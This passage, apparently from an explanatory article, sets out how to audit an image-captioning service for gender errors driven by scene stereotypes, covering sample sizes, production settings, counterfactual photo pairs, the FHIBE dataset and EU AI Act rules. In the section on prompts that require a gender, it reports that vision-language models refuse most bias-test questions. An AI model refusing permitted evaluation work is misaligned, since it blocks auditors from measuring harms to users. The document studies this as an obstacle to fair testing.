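When gender was hidden in a male-typed scene, the service used a male word 35 per cent of the time and never a female one. In neutral scenes, male words were ten times as common as female ones, which suggests a male default in addition to the effect of the scene. In female-typed scenes, male and female words were nearly equally common. An auditor who tested only male-typed scenes, such as ski slopes, would have attributed all of the bias to the scene.

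Errors in different cells also need different remedies. The remedy for unsupported guesses about hidden people is more training on neutral captions, or a word filter. Errors on women in plain view mean that the model is using the available evidence poorly, and a filter would only conceal that problem.

### How many photographs the audit needs

The number of photographs depends on the smallest difference the company wants to detect. For two groups with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each group is approximately

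$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The usual choices are a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm ($z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference ($z_{\beta}=0.84$). Distinguishing 2 per cent from 5 per cent then requires $7.84\times 0.0671/0.0009$, or about 585, photographs per group. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so 590 is a reasonable target. Distinguishing 2 from 12 per cent requires only about 100 photographs per group, while distinguishing 1 from 2 per cent requires about 2,300.

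Many published tests are much smaller. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used 60 pictures for each occupation, which is enough to show that a model nearly always guesses "male" but too few to show that an error is rare. A service with a true error rate of 5 per cent would make no errors in 60 photographs about 4.6 per cent of the time, since $0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$. A perfect result on 60 photographs is therefore compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5 per cent. With 600 photographs and no errors, the corresponding limit is 0.5 per cent.

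A small audit will rarely find a significant difference between women and men, so the lack of one doesn't show that the service is good enough. It is safer for the company to set a maximum error rate in advance and require evidence that each cell's true rate is below it. With a maximum of 2 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, a cell of 600 photographs may contain at most six errors. In the example, the cell for women in neutral scenes has nine errors. It fails even though its observed rate is 1.5 per cent, because a service with a true rate above 2 per cent could easily produce nine errors in 600 photographs. The company has to choose the maximum by judging the harm that errors cause, because it can't be derived from statistics alone.

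Testing many cells also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to 46 per cent for 12 independent tests at the 5 per cent level. The company can choose its most important comparison before the test, here women against men in male-typed scenes, and treat the other results as leads to follow up. If it wants all 12 to count equally, it can divide the 5 per cent level by 12, but it would then need about 1,020 per group to distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

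All these figures assume that the photographs are independent. Six pictures of the same woman are not, because a model that misreads her short hair once will probably do so again. The loss depends on how similar the results for one person are. If their correlation is 0.2 and each person appears six times, the effective sample is halved:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{600}{1+5\times0.2}=300$$

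Here $m$ is the number of pictures per person and $\rho$ is the correlation. Photographing more people is therefore better than taking more pictures of each person.

### The production settings

In the main test, the auditor should send photographs through the whole service, with the same hidden instructions, image resizing and filters that users will get. If the service samples its words at random, the auditor should have it caption each photograph several times, because one run can miss an error that users will encounter.

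Filters can change the results in ways that a test of the model alone would miss. Microsoft advises customers of version 3.2 of its captioning service to accept only captions with a confidence of at least 0.4. If captions of women in male-typed scenes tend to have low confidence, this threshold could remove many of the errors, but it would also leave those photographs without a description more often. The grid then needs another column for withheld captions.

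The company also has to repeat at least the most important cells in every language it offers. An audit in English would provide little evidence about captions in Spanish, where many nouns for people have a masculine and a feminine form and a neutral description may need different wording. Version 3.2 writes captions in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Japanese and Spanish, but the setting for gender-neutral captions exists only in version 4.0, which writes only in English.

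If the hidden instructions contain example captions, the auditor should test the system with them as written, then swap the genders and test again. Examples of one gender can shift errors onto the other, so the swap shows how easily the service could fail if somebody replaced a few captions. The auditor can also test whether examples that use "person" for people whose gender isn't visible reduce these errors.

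### Prompts that require a gender

Some users will ask a follow-up question about whether the person is a man or a woman. A forced-choice prompt shows what the model defaults to when it can't write "person". This is a stress test, so its results should not be added to the caption error rate. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe their forced-choice prompt as a controlled probe, not a realistic use of the models.

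Many models now decline to answer bias-test questions about the person in a picture. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, drew 300 prompts from each of four such tests and checked the answers by hand. GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 per cent of the prompts, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100 per cent. Open models refused 35 to 94 per cent. Newer versions may behave differently.

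With a refusal rate of 97 per cent, 600 photographs would yield 18 answers, too few to compare cells. Those 18 would also be unrepresentative, since the refusals are not random. The auditor should count refusals separately in each cell. A model is right to refuse to guess the gender of a masked skier, but refusing more often for women than for men when both are in plain view would itself be a fault.

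Models usually don't refuse when asked for a description. Hirota and colleagues object that the answers mix the effect of the person with that of the objects and background. This is a serious flaw for their purpose, which is to isolate the effect of a person's group. An audit of stereotypical cues, however, needs to measure the effect of the background, and the grid separates it from the effect of the person by showing every kind of person in every kind of scene.

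One method avoids refusals by asking about something other than the person pictured. The prompt presents a portrait as a photograph of the user and then requests, for example, a story about an imaginary person. None of the 20 models refused, and in all of them the characters' occupations or personalities varied with the user's apparent gender, with more mechanics for men and more nurses for women. On a scale where 100 is the maximum bias, GPT-5 scored 14.5 and InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.0. Some of each score may be due to chance, because an occupation that appears in only a few stories will rarely be split evenly between male and female users. An auditor can estimate that part by shuffling the gender labels and recalculating the score.

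This test would suit a photo service that also answers general questions, since a blind user might send a selfie and then ask for career advice. But it uses close-up portraits and measures what a model infers from a person's group, so it can't detect whether the model infers the group from context such as a snowboard.

Pronoun completion, in which the model fills in "his" or "her", is closer to the original problem and can reveal a gender gap that captions don't show. Xiang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two words directly. Customers of commercial services often can't do this, but they can ask for a longer description and count the pronouns in it. This test is also more realistic, because a five-sentence description of one person is awkward to write without pronouns.

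### Matched pictures and the rest of the caption

Even a careful grid compares different photographs. The woman on the ski slope may be further from the camera than the man, or wear a larger helmet. Counterfactual pairs remove such differences by changing only the person's apparent gender. The useful pairs are those in which the service gets one version right and the other wrong. If $b$ is the number of pairs with an error only on the woman, and $c$ the number with an error only on the man, the test statistic is

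$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose $b$ is 30 and $c$ is 12 in 600 pairs. Then $z$ is 18 divided by 6.5, or about 2.8. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred audits.

An auditor can make the pairs with an image editor, but has to check the results. When Chen and colleagues edited faces in real photographs, 97.9 per cent of the new pictures showed the intended race and gender. When a model had to choose between two pictures, they ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and kept it only if the model chose the same picture both times. They discarded 19.2 per cent of the comparisons, mostly because the model had refused to answer. Editing only the face is not enough for a test of gender words, because the body and hair may still suggest the original gender. But editing the whole person makes accidental changes more likely.

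Auditors can avoid editing images by hiring a man and a woman to pose in the same place. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used matched scenes with nobody, a man, a woman, or both. The scene with both is useful because a caption can contain the right two gender words and still swap what the people are doing. For example, a count of gender words would miss the error if a photograph of a woman teaching a man to ski were captioned "a man teaching a woman to ski".

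Matched pictures also help auditors check the words around the gender term. If two people wear the same jacket on the same slope, the captions should describe the jacket in the same way. If the service writes "a man adjusting his snowboard" for one and "a woman posing with a snowboard" for the other, raters who can see both photographs should mark each detail as visible or not, without knowing what result the auditor expects. A leakage score can show that captions of women and men differ in wording, but only a check like this separates accurate differences from invented ones. It also catches an invented suit and tie that remain in a caption after a filter has changed "man" to "person".

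### When to look inside the model

Internal measurements are worth adding when the company will use the model's internal numbers directly, for example to search a user's photo album. An audit of captions can't show how the search treats people whose gender is hidden. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say this reuse is the risk they have in mind. Internal tests can also help a developer who plans to retrain the model, because an association missing from the current captions might reappear afterwards.

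These measurements require access to the model's weights, and they can't show that an association causes an error. LALS, the score developed by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, also depends on the method used to convert image patches into a form that can be compared with words. The researchers have not tested how much the scores would change with a different method, and they consider scores from the early layers less reliable. Their check that empty scenes score close to zero used only ten images. Experiments that change the model's internal numbers and observe its answer give better evidence of a cause, but only for the models and prompts tested.

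A good internal score is weak evidence that the association is absent, because the model may store it in a form that the measurement doesn't detect. Such a score therefore doesn't justify launching a model whose captions fail the grid.

### Who supplies the labels

The labels for the grid should not come from captions, since annotators often guess gender from the same cues as the models. One solution is to show raters only a cut-out of the person and let them choose "woman", "man" or "can't tell". A photograph belongs in a visible cell if nearly all the raters agree on a gender, and in the hidden cell if most of them can't tell. Other raters can classify the scene from a version with the person removed, so that neither group sees the combination of person and scene that the audit is testing.

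The cut-out still includes clothing, so raters may call someone in pink ski gear a woman. The auditor should record each person's clothing and hair length, and include women with short hair and men in bright colours. Otherwise a service that infers gender from pink jackets will score well because the raters did the same.

Onlookers' labels also can't show whether a caption describes a person correctly. The people in the photographs have to provide that information themselves, which requires their consent. The auditor should ask how each person wants a caption to describe them, because their identity alone doesn't determine this. Some non-binary people may want "person", and others may prefer a description of their hair and clothes.

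Non-binary participants need their own group in the results. They don't belong in the hidden cell, because their appearance is visible and the service may respond to it differently. Leaving them out, as most studies do, hides the errors that may hurt most. The group will probably be small, and the company should say so, because even if the service makes no errors on 60 independent participants, the true error rate could be almost 5 per cent. The company should also ask participants how serious each error is, because a count gives equal weight to calling a masked skier a "man" and using that word for someone who has asked people not to.

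### FHIBE, a test collection based on consent

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in 2025, meets several of these requirements. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that it contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults who consented to their use and were paid. The participants reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry, skin tone and hairstyle, and what they were doing with any objects in the picture. Annotators outlined each person, so an auditor can cover the person or the background without extra work.

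FHIBE records pronouns, not gender identity or sex. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader says that people more often disclose pronouns publicly, and that pronouns reveal less about a person's identity, history or biology. This is a sensible choice for captions, since a caption that uses "her" implies that the person uses that pronoun. But pronouns don't always determine the right noun, because a person who uses "she" may not want a caption to call her "a woman".

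The collection has already revealed faults in vision-language models. *FHIBE*, an account by a member of the Sony team, reports that CLIP misgendered people because of their hairstyle and presentation. BLIP-2, a captioning and question-answering model, disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with rural surroundings and gave toxic answers that associated them with crime. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) adds that some gendered prompts produced toxic language.

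The CLIP result involves a stereotypical cue on the person, so a test that varied only the scene would have missed it. The rural result is harder to interpret because participants took their photographs in real surroundings, which may differ between groups, and a model that writes "village" for a photograph of a village has made no mistake. Participants also recorded the type of scene, so an auditor can compare people from different groups in similar places.

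FHIBE can't fill the grid by itself. It contains no empty scenes, and nobody selected its photographs to combine women with male-typed settings or to hide people's gender. The labels in the datasheet don't include human-written captions, which measures such as LIC need for comparison. Older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented, and people of African and Asian ancestry are over-represented. Because there are about six photographs per main participant, the effective sample size is smaller than 10,318.

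Hutiri and Hoag state that nobody may use the photographs in Sony AI's dataset to train AI systems, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. AIhub quotes Alice Xiang as saying that the terms prohibit training gender or race classifiers. A leakage test trains a classifier to guess gender from captions, so an auditor should ask Sony whether the exception covers it. Sony AI explains that participants can withdraw their photographs at any time. An auditor who repeats the test a year later may have a slightly different set, and should compare results only for the photographs that appear in both.

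A practical plan would use FHIBE for visible people in everyday settings and commission new photographs, with the same kind of consent, for the rest. If 100 people posed both visibly and in full protective gear in two scenes of each type, each type would have 200 photographs of visible people and 200 of hidden people. That is enough to find a cell with a 12 per cent error rate, but not to certify that a cell's error rate is below 1 per cent.

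### What developers disclose

Microsoft warns about wrong gender words in its image captions, but it gives no error rate and does not say whether such errors are more common for women in scenes stereotypically associated with men. It asks customers to report any errors they find. The captions supply alt text in PowerPoint, Word and the Edge browser, so many people who hear them have never seen the warning.

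AI developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its tests and known limits. An auditor should check whether the card reports any results on inferring traits from photographs, and whether those tests varied the scene, the person or both. A low error rate on clear portraits doesn't show how accurately the model describes masked skiers, and a high refusal rate for questions about identity doesn't show what it writes in an ordinary caption. Even a thorough card describes the model before the deploying company adds its own prompt and filters.

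### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its restrictions on biometric categorisation, the use of biometric data to assign people to groups, could affect a photo description service, as could its provisions on tests for bias.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender is not on that list. The Act treats some other biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes as high-risk, which brings further duties. It is doubtful whether a captioning service counts as a categorisation system, since its purpose is to describe pictures.

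Inference from the background appears to fall outside these rules. The notes to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* give the Act's definition of biometric data, which covers personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. A snowboard or a sparsely furnished room is not such a characteristic. Clothing probably isn't either, but a model processes it together with the body, so it would be hard to prove that only the clothes affected the inference. The prohibition may therefore cover a system that infers someone's religion from their face but not one that infers it from a picture on the wall.

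The Act's rules on bias testing depend on the consequences of a bias, not the cue behind it. Providers of high-risk systems have to look for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. If a vision-language model used to screen job applicants rated people lower because of the room behind them, the duty could apply even if their faces played no part. The Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use, but not describing photographs for blind people.

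The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, permits but does not require bias tests with sensitive data for systems that are not high-risk. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission, but the new Article 4a extends it to other providers and to organisations that use the systems. The article states that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias, so a company launching the photo service in the worked example could skip the audit without breaching this article.

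A company that runs the audit has to meet strict conditions to use special categories of data under EU data protection law. These include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender as such, so the conditions matter most when an audit also covers race or disability. The company has to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

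An auditor can justify the condition on synthetic data because image generators have stereotypes of their own, so a test made only from their pictures may measure the generator's stereotypes as well as the service's. The condition could still be contentious, because generated pictures are cheap and avoid most privacy problems. The ban on sharing is hard to follow when the model runs on another company's servers. A company could help by keeping the sensitive labels in-house and sending only the photographs, but a photograph can itself reveal someone's religion or disability, so the company would still need legal advice.

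The European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys or medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

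Technical standards for compliance are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Until those are published, a company that wants to test for stereotypical cues has to choose its own scenes, sample sizes and maximum error rate.
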